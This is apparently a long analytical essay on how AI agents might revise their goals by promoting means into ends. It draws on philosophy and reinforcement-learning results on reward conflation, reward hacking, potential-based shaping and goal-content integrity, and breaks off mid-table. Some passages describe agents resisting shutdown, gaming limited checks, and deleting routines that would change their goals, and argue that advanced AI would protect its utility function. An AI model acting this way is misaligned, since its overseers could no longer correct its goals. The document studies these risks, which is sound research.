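In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) points out in reply that many agent programs have no quantity to maximise. In planning systems, a goal is usually a symbolic description of a state that either holds or doesn't, so the goal would be "enough paperclips" instead of "as many paperclips as possible". Such a program can have several goals and no final one. Researchers have studied how it should choose among its goals, but they have no widely agreed way for it to add new ones. NARS derives new goals by a method of its own.

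Dennis also rejects the finality argument, because it assumes a perfect reasoner. A real agent can't evaluate every action in time, so it may settle for one that is good enough, or prefer a safe action to a risky one with higher expected utility. Its model of the world is also imperfect, so it might change its utility function by accident. If it doesn't simply maximise expected utility, it might also change the function on purpose. This refutes the claim that a rational agent will never change its goal, but a change based on a poor prediction is no more likely to be good.

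Dennis then asks what Totschnig's "values" could be in a program. One possibility is a higher utility function that replaces "maximise paperclips" with another task once the world has enough paperclips. That higher function would then be the agent's fixed final goal. Dennis doubts that this makes the agent less than fully autonomous, since most people who watched it switch between tasks would call it autonomous. Values could also be symbolic rules, as in a proposed "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's targeting decisions under the laws of war. Existing systems mostly use values to constrain the pursuit of goals, not to produce new ones, though Dennis sees no reason in principle why values couldn't do both. An agent that revises its goals might still be friendly if people can choose its values and make them permanent, but there is no such assurance if it finds its values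 for itself.

### Petersen's argument from coherence

Petersen makes the most hopeful argument. He tries to show that an agent that works out its own ends will tend to arrive at ethical ones. He starts from the point that complex goals are hard to write down in full. Even the goal of maximising paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap at the first touch. The designers can't answer every such question in advance, so the agent must fill in the details itself. Petersen proposes that it look for *coherence*, a good fit among its possible goals, its plans and its beliefs. A goal that both requires and forbids tiny paperclips, for example, needs repair. He thinks this avoids Hume's dilemma because coherence can guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself.

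Petersen then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. His example is Hortense, a character from the philosopher Sharon Street, who doesn't care about pain on any *future* Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day comes she will care very much and try to cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she barely counts as one agent.

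Because anyone can copy and alter software, Petersen sees no sharp line between a software agent's future self and its descendant, or between the agent and the people whose purposes it inherited. A paperclip maximiser would therefore treat its designers' goals as continuous with its own, realise that they wanted paperclips for holding paper, and make useful ones. If its designer was a mad scientist seeking revenge on an office-supply boss, it would also consider the goals of the people who had shaped hers. It would eventually try to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

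Petersen's argument is weakest at the step from understanding other people's goals to sharing them. He mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. Testing a set of goals for coherence doesn't settle whose goals belong in the set. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. A paperclip maximiser might likewise know exactly why its designers wanted paperclips and treat this only as a fact about history. Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical, and his argument doesn't cover machines whose goals are simple enough to specify exactly.

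### Reflection as part of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a generally intelligent agent would be able to reflect on its goals. The standard argument that AI threatens human existence combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that machines may become far more intelligent than people. Müller and Cannon accept both claims but think the two use "intelligence" in different senses. In their view, the orthogonality thesis is true of *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, but a machine that could escape human control would need *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to ask what a task is for. An adult playing chess with a small child, for instance, may see that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

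Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent program whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it could never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

In reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) separates considering a thought from accepting it. The program can consider whether some things matter more than Go, but it will accept that they do only if it finds this true, and greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods. If "more important" means by the program's own goal, the thought is false. If it means by some other standard, such as keeping the Ten Commandments, the program can accept the thought without caring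 about that standard.

Häggström says moral truth would change the program's goal only if three disputed claims all hold: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it is true. He also admits a circularity in his own position. He had argued that a paperclip maximiser that switched to a worthier goal was never really a paperclip maximiser, but this assumes that stable final goals are possible, which would be in doubt if the Tall Order were true.

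Häggström's argument is stronger when an agent has one clear goal. Müller and Cannon draw their evidence from people, who, they note, often reflect on their goals when two goals conflict. A program whose only goal is to win at Go has nothing to weigh against winning. An agent that keeps turning means into ends would acquire several ends, and might then have to decide which mattered more.

### When a revision is an improvement

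Totschnig, Dennis, and Müller and Cannon show at most that an agent can revise its ends. Müller and Cannon even think that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent agent might accept them. Judging whether a revision is good requires a standard, and the standards in these arguments lead to different judgments of the delivery robot's new end of staying charged.

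If the robot judges by its old goal, as Häggström expects, the new end is an improvement only if more parcels arrive. By this standard, a complete change of goal is occasionally an improvement. Häggström imagines that a stronger AI captures a paperclip maximiser and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the captive refuses, the stronger AI will destroy every paperclip it finds. The captive rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

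By Dewey's standard, the robot's new end of keeping its battery charged might be a good response to a month of flat batteries, but the robot should revise it again if it stays on the dock while customers cancel. Schmidtz's standard hardly applies, since the robot doesn't need something to live for unless a designer gives it that need. Petersen's standard would count against the new end from the start, because the designers wanted a charged battery only so that the robot could deliver parcels. For Totschnig, the verdict depends on the values the robot comes to recognise, so nobody can know it in advance.

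A rule that checks only whether charging was useful applies none of these standards. The paper *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) gives the standard its own place in the formula for updating a goal:

$$G_{t+1} = f(G_t,\, S_t,\, \Delta_t,\, E_t)$$

Here G is the goal, S is the state of the world as the agent perceives it, and Δ is the gap between them. E is a set of constraints such as ethical rules, company policies and users' preferences. A designer could use E to specify which revisions count as improvements. But if E stays fixed and always takes priority, Hume's dilemma arises again, because satisfying E is then the agent's real final goal. If E can change as well, the designer needs another standard for judging changes to E.

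## What one round of turning means into ends does to behaviour

A new end, such as the delivery robot's staying charged, can do a lot of harm even if it carries little weight and the steps it rewards are useful. Marklund and colleagues show this with an environment of only three states, in which a small reward for a means keeps the agent from ever reaching the original end.

The paper is about badly specified human goals. In its setup, a person has a true goal that never changes, someone writes down or trains a distorted version of it, and an ordinary agent maximises the distorted version. The paper doesn't cover agents that rewrite their own reward, so applying its result to them is an inference.

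### Degrees of conflation

Let r be the person's true reward and V\* the value of each state to an agent that follows the best policy for r. The agent actually maximises a third function, r̂, which its designers hoped would match r. By the paper's definition, r̂ conflates reward and value if

$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The number β is the *degree of conflation*, the share of value in the mixture. As β approaches 0, r̂ approaches the true reward, and at 1 it is pure value. The constants c and k are there because the choice of units shouldn't matter. If someone doubles every reward, or adds 3 to all of them, the agent ranks its policies exactly as before.

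Because the paper averages reward over the long run, differences in V\* measure the advantage of starting in one state rather than another. If one state's V\* is 10 points higher, an agent that starts there and acts optimally will collect 10 more points in total.

### The three-state example

The agent spends most of its time in a *common state*, where the reward is 0. A middle state has a reward of −1 and is useful only as a way to the terminal state, which has a large reward M. In the common and middle states, the agent can *move* or *stay* indefinitely. A move from the common state reaches the middle state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. A move from the middle state always reaches the terminal state, and from there the agent always returns to the common state.

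Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the middle state and one in the terminal state. It earns 0 − 1 + 100 = 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 a step, which is the best possible average. Now suppose that r̂ gives the middle state 5 points instead of −1 and is otherwise correct.

| Policy | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
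|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle through all three states | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the mistaken reward goes to the middle and stays there. The terminal state is still worth 100 points, but collecting them sends the agent back to a long wait in the common state, when it could have been earning 5 points a step in the middle.

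The middle state is worth 97.06 more than the common state, because starting there saves a wait of about 100 steps, each worth 0.97 on average. The terminal state is worth 99.03 more than the common state. The middle is therefore almost as valuable as the terminal state, though their true rewards are −1 and 100, respectively, so mixing in a little value raises the middle's reward quickly. A β of about 0.06 raises it to the mistaken 5, but the agent already abandons the terminal state at a β of about 0.02, when the middle's reward passes 0.99.

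The change from −1 to 5 is "slight" next to the 100 points at the terminal state, but it is large next to the 0.97 a step that the best policy earns, and the second comparison determines what the agent does.

In the example, the middle state is worth 97 points more than the common state to an agent that moves on to the terminal state. Once the agent stays in the middle state for its own sake, it loses that value because it no longer moves on. Better estimates of usefulness wouldn't prevent this failure, since the estimates were already perfect.

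The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more patient. The paper's agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, but we can instead give it a discount factor and keep the mistaken reward at 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the middle is worth 50 and cycling from there is worth about 102, so the agent moves on. With 0.99, staying is worth 500 and cycling about 203, so it stays. The impatient agent behaves well only because it gives little weight to the long wait that follows.

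### The theorem and its geometry

The paper's Theorem 1 generalises the calculation to other numbers. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best by the mistaken reward has a true average of −1, the lowest possible in the example. The proof works whenever ε is less than a third of the chosen minimum and M is more than 9 divided by the square of that minimum. For a minimum of 0.06, M would have to exceed 2,500. The worked example already fails with M at 100, so these bounds are more cautious than necessary.

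Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a triangle in which each point represents how a policy divides its time among the three states over a long run. The bottom left corner represents spending all the time in the common state, the bottom right corner the middle state, and the top corner the terminal state. A policy that stays in the common state or the middle state is at the corresponding bottom corner. A policy that cycles spends 98% of its time in the common state and about 1% in each of the others, so it is close to the bottom left corner and barely above the base. Every achievable policy lies in the very flat triangle between these three points.

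A reward function corresponds to an arrow across the drawing, and the best policy is the corner of the flat triangle that lies furthest in the arrow's direction. The true reward points almost straight up because the terminal state has a much higher reward than the others, so cycling is the best policy. The edge from cycling to the bottom right corner is nearly horizontal, so if the arrow tilts slightly to the right, towards V\*, the bottom right corner becomes the furthest. The agent's behaviour therefore changes abruptly as β grows. At a β of 0.019 it cycles exactly as the person wants, and at 0.021 it never reaches the terminal state.

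*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same geometry to environments with any finite number of states. In larger environments, the set of achievable policies has many more corners. As an agent gets better at maximizing a mistaken reward, the true reward may rise at first and then stop rising, depending on the angles between the two rewards and the edges of the set. The all-or-nothing jump comes from the three-state example, and larger environments may have milder corners between the extremes.

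Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call an average of −1 *severe misalignment* because no policy can do worse. Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), argues against using the worst case as a yardstick for catastrophe, because a malicious agent would bring about the worst case, whereas the usual worry is about an agent that does harm as a by-product. It proposes two other reference points: how well things would go with no agent, and how well they would go if events had nothing to do with what people want. An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from the first towards the second. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot, but hardly causes a catastrophe. If the world without an agent would remain in the common state, an average of −1 is also worse than no agent, but a model with three abstract states doesn't have enough detail for us to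 judge whether the loss is minor or catastrophic.

### When an environment is sensitive

Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They identify two properties that they expect to make other environments sensitive to conflation:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

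In his lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy uses chess as an example of a game whose true reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Players protect their queen only because it helps them win. Suppose a designer adds 0.05 points for every move on which the program still has its queen. Twenty quiet moves with the queen on the board then earn as much as a win, which ends the game. The program can therefore score more by delaying a win that it could have at once.

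The same pattern appears in an agent trained in a simulated tomato garden. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the true reward function rewarded the agent for watering each tomato once, but a function learned from human preferences rewarded it whenever it entered a square with a tomato. The agent stayed at one tomato instead of visiting them all. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can produce conflation, and they describe cases from video games.

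Whether the delivery robot has the same problem depends on its routes. If a trip leaves the battery low for 5 minutes, the robot gives up 5 of the points it gets for staying charged and earns 10 for the parcel, so it keeps delivering. If the trip and the recharging take 30 minutes, it would give up 30 points to earn 10, so it stays on the dock. The same promoted means, with the same weight, can therefore be harmless in a small town and stop all deliveries in a large one. A designer who tested the rule only on short trips would not see the problem.

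### Applying the result to goal revision

The calculation carries over to an agent that rewrites its own reward, because it doesn't depend on where the mistaken numbers came from. In the three-state example, the agent stays in the middle whenever the reward there is greater than both

$$\hat{r}(\text{common}) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\hat{r}(\text{common}) + \varepsilon\,\hat{r}(\text{terminal})}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

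If a promotion rule adds 5 points for the middle state to the agent's goal, the agent will behave as if its designer had typed in the 5 by mistake. Removing the old goal makes the problem worse. An agent that replaced its reward entirely with value (β = 1) would earn about 97 a step by staying in the middle and only about 1.9 by cycling.

Other parts of the argument don't apply as well. Conflation as the paper defines it shifts the rewards of all states towards their values, while a promotion rule may change only one state's reward. With three states, the change from −1 to 5 happens to fit the definition, but changing one reward in a larger environment usually wouldn't. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for real settings.

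In the paper, "misalignment" means that the agent fails by the standard of the person's goal, which stays the same. An agent that has revised its own goal no longer uses the old reward, and it does very well in the middle state by the new reward. The loss is measured by the standard of the designers, or of the agent before the revision.

### A way to reward progress without changing the goal

An agent that earns rewards only at the end of a task may take a very long time to learn anything, so designers often want to reward useful steps along the way. This is called *reward shaping*. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to do it without changing which policies are best.

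In lecture slides with the same title, Klassen (2016) introduces their result with a bicycle. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride one in 1998, rewarding it for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen reduces this to a short track on which every step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point every time it goes forward and back, forever.

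Ng and colleagues give each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, that says how promising the state seems. When the agent goes from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor. On Klassen's track there is no discounting, so γ is 1, and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now costs 4. Going forward and back costs 2 points in all, exactly what the two steps cost before anyone added a bonus.

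The same cancellation happens on every route. Over a whole run, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. (This requires γ below 1 and potentials that don't grow without limit.) Only the potential of the starting state remains. The agent can't change where it started, so shaping shifts the total for every policy by the same amount and the best policies stay the best.

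The delivery robot shows how this differs from promotion. The dock's value of 8.1 and the road's value of 9 both stand for the same 10-point parcel. Suppose a rule adds each state's value to the reward on every visit, and the robot can turn round in the road. Each trip from the dock to the road and back then earns it 8.1 + 9 = 17.1 extra points, which is more than the parcel is worth, and it can repeat the trip indefinitely without delivering anything.

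If the designer uses the same values as potentials, the step from the dock to the road adds 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, and the step back adds 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. Waiting at the dock adds −0.81 a step. The robot loses points unless it heads for the door, so the shaping rewards encourage the right behaviour. Klassen notes that setting the potential to the true value would make learning easy, which is why a rough estimate of value is a natural choice of potential.

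The method also removes the trap in the three-state example. Without discounting, the agent gains about 97 points when it enters the middle state and 2 more when it moves to the terminal state. It loses 99 when it returns to the common state, so cycling still earns 0.97 a step on average. Staying in the middle state adds nothing after the first visit, so it earns the correct −1 a step.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward that doesn't take the potential form, apart from rescaling, may make a worse policy look best. A point for every charged minute doesn't take that form. It may be harmless on short delivery routes, but nobody can guarantee that without knowing the routes.

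Rewards for subgoals can be potential-based. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. The state records which flags the agent already has, so it can't earn another bonus by collecting the same flag twice.

In potential-based shaping, every state in which a run can end must have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. Otherwise the agent keeps the last potential it received, and it may prefer to finish in a state that only looks promising. The same paper notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training, which matters for an agent that uses its own improving estimates of value. However, the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning is unresolved,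 according to Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

A wrong potential can slow learning down but doesn't change which policies are best. An error in the subtraction is more serious. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Bradley Knox and others on a reward called the *optimal advantage*, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. This reward preserves the best policies when exact, but agents trained on learned approximations performed poorly in a set of simple tasks.

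These guarantees hold because shaping doesn't revise the goal. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that shaping rewards affect an agent's learning in the same way as suitably adjusting its initial estimates of how good its actions are. The robot's discovery that a charged battery helps with deliveries can therefore speed up its learning as a hint about means. A designer needs promotion only if the robot should keep valuing a charged battery when charging no longer helps with deliveries, which potential-based shaping can't achieve.

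## Where repeated revision settles

A goal-revision rule stays in the agent after its first use. When the agent applies the rule again, it starts from the revised goal, finds out what is useful for that goal, and promotes that to a goal. How much of the original goal remains after many rounds depends mainly on whether the agent can undo its choices and whether the rule keeps a copy of the original goal. The calculations below illustrate this with standard facts about Markov chains (systems that move between states with fixed probabilities). They are not a published result.

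### How the differences fade

Suppose the delivery robot is always in one of two states, out delivering or at the depot. It earns 1 point for each step it is out and 0 for each step at the depot. When it is out, it stays out with probability 0.9 and returns with probability 0.1. When it is at the depot, it leaves with probability 0.2 and stays with probability 0.8. For now, its policy never changes. If P is the table of these probabilities and I is the identity matrix, the rule is

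$$r \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,r + \beta K r, \qquad K = (1-\gamma)(I-\gamma P)^{-1}.$$

Without the factor 1 − γ, Kr would be the value of each state, which is a discounted total of present and future rewards. The factor turns that total into a weighted average. When γ is 0.9, the present step has weight 0.1, the next 0.09, the one after 0.081, and so on. Usefulness and reward are then on the same scale, and β is the share of usefulness mixed in each round, much as in a single round of conflation. With β at 0.5, the rewards change as follows.

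| Rounds of revision | Out delivering | At the depot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

Every new reward is a weighted average of the old ones. The depot's new reward is 24% of the old reward for being out plus 76% of its own old reward. If an agent's policy can take it from any state to any other, each state's reward enters every average, so the range from highest to lowest shrinks by at least some fixed proportion each round. Here the gap is multiplied by about 0.635 each round and is about 0.011 after ten rounds. Both rewards approach 2/3, because the robot spends two thirds of its time out and the averaging leaves its long-run average reward unchanged. The goal fades faster when the robot is more patient. With γ at 0.99, the gap is multiplied by about 0.52 each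 round.

A smaller gap doesn't change any choices by itself. Every row of the table is a rescaled and shifted version of the first, so the robot still prefers delivering after ten rounds and becomes exactly indifferent only in the limit. A real robot would stop preferring delivery sooner. If being out also carries a penalty of 0.02 a step for battery wear, and the rule leaves that penalty unchanged, the robot prefers the depot from the ninth round on. Even without the penalty, the gap is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to register after about 80 rounds.

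### Rescaling the rewards

A designer could prevent the fading by stretching the rewards back to their full range after each round. This restores the original goal exactly when there are two states, but usually not when there are more, because some differences in reward fade faster than others.

Suppose the robot serves a north town and a south town, each with a door and a dock. It earns 1 point a step at the north door, 0.9 at the south door and nothing at either dock. At each step it has a 1% chance of changing towns, and it is equally likely to be at the door or the dock of whichever town it is in. After ten rounds with the same β and γ, and a final stretch to the range from 0 to 1, the rewards are:

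| | Original reward | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| North door | 1 | 1 |
| North dock | 0 | 0.90 |
| South door | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| South dock | 0 | 0 |

The robot initially cared about doors and hardly at all about towns, but these priorities have now reversed. From the sixth round on, it prefers sitting at the north dock to standing at a customer's door in the south.

This happens because being at a door tells the robot nothing about where it will be next, while being in the north means it will probably stay there for a long time. Long-lasting advantages contribute more to value. If a difference between states shrinks by a factor μ with each step the robot takes, each round of revision shrinks it by

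$$1-\beta+\beta\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\mu}.$$

The difference between the towns has a μ of 0.98 and a factor of 0.92, while the difference between door and dock has a μ of 0 and a factor of 0.55. After many rounds of rescaling, only what changes most slowly in the environment survives, provided the original goal gave it any weight. The result here is a preference for the north town, which is neither widely useful nor what the designer wanted. One might have hoped that repeated promotion would instead produce something like Roko's Universal Instrumental Values.

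### When the agent plans afresh each round

An agent whose goal has changed would normally change its policy too. In the three-state example from the previous section, doing so can suddenly make things worse. Suppose the agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 and a β of 0.5, and finds the best policy for its current rewards before each revision.

| Rounds of revision | Common | Middle | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
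| 0 | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 4.27 | 55.35 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 5.19 | 30.83 |

After one round, moving on from the middle state is worth 61 points and staying there is worth 43, so the agent still does what its designers wanted and a test would find nothing wrong. After the second round, moving on is worth 40 and staying is worth 52, so the agent stays there permanently. Later rounds pull the other two rewards towards 5.19. A mistaken 5 points on the middle state alone didn't stop an agent with this discount factor from moving on, but here the rule has also cut the terminal reward by more than two thirds.

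To find where this process can stop, set the new reward equal to the old one. The reward must then equal 1 − γ times the value under the best policy. Substituting this into the usual equation for value, V(s) = r(s) + γ max E[V(s′)], gives

$$r(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[r(s') \mid s, a\right].$$

In words, each state's reward must equal the average reward of the next state under the best available action. If the agent can get from any state to any other, only a constant reward satisfies this. From a state with the lowest reward, no action can give a higher average next reward, since the best action only equals the lowest reward. No action can give a lower average either, because no state has a lower reward. So every state that can follow also has the lowest reward. The same is true of the states that can follow those, and so on for every state the agent can reach, which is all of them.

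The rewards converge to a constant under these conditions. This is because a policy that tries every action at random would keep averaging the rewards together, and the best policy does at least as well from every state. But the constant can differ from the one for a fixed policy. If the robot can stay out delivering indefinitely, it gets 1 point for each step it does so, and the depot's reward also rises to 1.

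Differences in reward can last through repeated revision when choices are irreversible. Suppose the robot is back in the depot and the doors lock behind it when it leaves. The warehouse gives a reward of 1 per step, the museum 0.4 and the depot 0. The robot can never leave the warehouse or the museum, so the usefulness of each equals its own reward, and the rule changes neither reward. The depot's reward rises towards 1 because the robot can go from there to the warehouse. In the limit, the robot has no preference between waiting in the depot and entering the warehouse, but it still avoids the museum. The first goal therefore remains as a ranking of the places the robot can't leave.

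Mistakes can last in the same way. The condition for a fixed point allows any depot reward of 1 or more, since the robot can stay there. If a bad estimate sets that reward to 5, the robot stays in the depot, and the rule keeps the reward at 5 in every later round. If the robot could go back and forth, the same mistake would eventually spread to every state and stop affecting the robot's choices.

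### Choosing a new goal each time

An agent could instead discard its old goal and pick another from a list. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, studies an agent that chooses which state to treat as its goal and receives a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. If it chooses the goal with the highest value, it keeps picking the nearest one it can achieve. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent can stay at its goal, a dock three steps away has a value of 7.3 and a customer twenty steps away has a value of 1.2. Gershman also warns of agents that cycle among a few goals or put themselves in "perpetual bliss" by making every state rewarding.

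His remedy is to choose goals by *expected prediction error*, which is the difference between how well the agent will do at a goal and how well it expects to do. A goal scores nothing once the agent knows how to reach it, so the agent moves on. Making every state rewarding doesn't help, because the agent soon comes to expect the reward.

This works well for open-ended learning, which is Gershman's purpose, but it would suit a delivery service poorly, because the robot would stop pursuing deliveries once it had mastered them. Gershman also considers mixing in some ordinary value, so that the agent still prefers better outcomes when it has nothing left to learn. At that point the agent would choose among its goals by value alone, and it would again choose the nearest one.

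### Keeping the original goal in every round

The simplest protection against fading is to add usefulness to the *original* reward r₀ each time:

$$r \leftarrow r_0 + \beta K r.$$

In the first two-state example, the gap grows from 1 to 1.14 after one round and settles near 1.16, with rewards of about 1.72 for being out and 0.56 for the depot. Any starting reward leads to the same result, because each round halves the influence of whatever came before. An early mistake therefore disappears, as long as it isn't in r₀. (The scaling of K matters here. If the rule added half of the raw value instead, the rewards would grow without limit.)

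The settled goal is still not the original one. Written out, it is r₀ + βKr₀ + β²K²r₀ and so on, so it contains the whole of the usefulness added in the first round and some more from each later round. What this does to behaviour turns out to be quite simple if the agent plans afresh each time. Putting r = r₀ + β(1 − γ)V into the equation for value gives

$$\bigl(1-\beta(1-\gamma)\bigr)\,V(s) = r_0(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, a\right].$$

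Apart from its scale, this is the equation for an agent with the original reward and a discount factor of γ/(1 − β(1 − γ)). With γ at 0.9 and β at 0.5, the agent acts as if its discount factor were about 0.947. It used to prefer 10 points at the next step to 16 points six steps away, but now it prefers the 16. Its priorities have changed, but much less than if it had lost the goal.

In the three-state example, the anchored agent keeps cycling, as it should, but its settled rewards are 0.87, 4.72 and 106.09, so the middle state now looks attractive in itself. A more patient agent later trained on these rewards, with a discount factor of 0.99, stays in the middle state. The rewards after a single anchored round already have this effect. Anchoring stops the distortion from growing indefinitely but doesn't remove it.

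*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) describes a similar compromise in a fleet of agents. Oversight pulls each agent's goal towards a target, while agents whose goals capture more resources gain influence. If the pull is strong enough for the fleet to settle, it generally does so at some distance from the target. The distance grows with the variety of goals in the fleet and with the extra resources that agents capture by deviating. It is inversely proportional to the strength of the oversight, so stronger oversight reduces the distance but never to zero. Reaching zero would require making the target the goal that captures the most resources. Similarly, lowering β in the anchored rule reduces the distortion, but some remains for any β above zero.

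### People who choose their own outlook

Economists have studied this kind of revision in people. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model a person who chooses both their actions and the *worldview* by which they will judge their experiences. The person evaluates a possible future partly by their present worldview and partly by the one they expect to hold then. A person with more *mindset flexibility* gives more weight to the anticipated worldview. By contrast, the revision rules above change an agent's goal whether or not the change would serve its present goal.

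Where the person ends up can depend on where they started. In the basic case, Bernheim and colleagues consider two worldviews that favour different actions, and allow mixtures of the two. They prove that a person whose initial mixture is on one side of a threshold adopts the first worldview completely and keeps it, while a person on the other side does the same with the second. A long enough temporary ban on one action, or a temporary tax or subsidy, can push someone across the threshold permanently. A worldview will also last if it rates its favourite action more highly than any other worldview rates that action, and the person's mindset is inflexible enough.

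When one worldview makes *everything* more satisfying, including the action that the other worldview favours, the person instead drifts towards that worldview, sometimes in several steps. At first they do what they always did but enjoy it more. Each step makes the next one easier to accept, and eventually they hold the new worldview completely and switch to an action that their original worldview ranked lower. A person who wrongly believes at every step that they will never change again also stops changing after a finite number of steps, because each switch has to bring more satisfaction than the last.

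Path dependence also causes trouble for idealising subjectivism, the metaethical view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of them would value it, perhaps after learning all the facts. Two versions of the same person might learn the same facts in a different order and end up with different values. Many of these possible selves might still agree on rejecting certain options, which would give some guidance. But it isn't enough for an idealised self to approve of the process that produced it, since a successfully brainwashed self could approve of its brainwashing too.

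### Stable goals and good goals

The fixed points above include a reward that is the same everywhere, a reward that gives 5 points for a depot because of an old mistake, and an anchored goal that gives later rewards more weight than the designer intended. All three are stable because the rule that produced them will not change them again. Knowing that a goal is stable helps predict the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the goal is worth having, since the most stable goal of all, a constant reward, gives the agent no reason to do anything.

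Steady improvement on a test does not show that an agent's goal is getting better. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that may update themselves only when an automatic check approves. A practical check has to stop after limited testing, and the paper constructs a chain of updates in which every step raises the score on that limited test while lowering the agent's true performance.

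## Whether an agent would keep a rule that rewrites its goal

A goal-revision rule can reshape an agent's goal over many rounds only if it keeps running, and an agent that understands its own design might interfere with it. Suppose the delivery robot knows that tonight a routine will make staying charged one of its ends. It can predict how that will affect its deliveries, and it may delete the routine this afternoon.

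### The argument for keeping a goal

Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, explain the reasoning with an agent that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Because the agent hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and the old goal will usually lead to more.

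Bostrom calls this motive *goal-content integrity* and thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can copy itself or move to another body, so it makes no difference to the robot's goal which machine carries the parcels, as long as the replacement has the same goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion about the Gödel machine, his design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) quotes him as saying that such a machine can change its utility function only if it first proves that the change is useful according to its current one.

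Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions, and they agree on three:

- **The agent has preferences about its own goals.** It might have the final goal of becoming an agent that compassion motivates.
- **Part of the goal costs too much to store or process.** A robot that will never leave Oslo could drop a long clause about deliveries at sea.
- **Other agents can see the goal and respond to it.** The robot might make keeping its promises an end so that customers trust it, or add a taste for costly revenge to deter thieves.

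Bostrom adds that others may want an agent to have a certain goal, which gives it a reason to change its goal to satisfy or frustrate them. An agent might also translate its goal into new concepts when its picture of the world changes. Finally, an agent might treat its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It might then adopt a goal that is altruistic towards them, because this would be evidence that they had done the same. But Bostrom notes that it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal.

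### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into theorems. In their model, each action also determines the agent's next utility function, and whether the agent keeps its current one depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | How it expects its later self to act |
|---|---|---|
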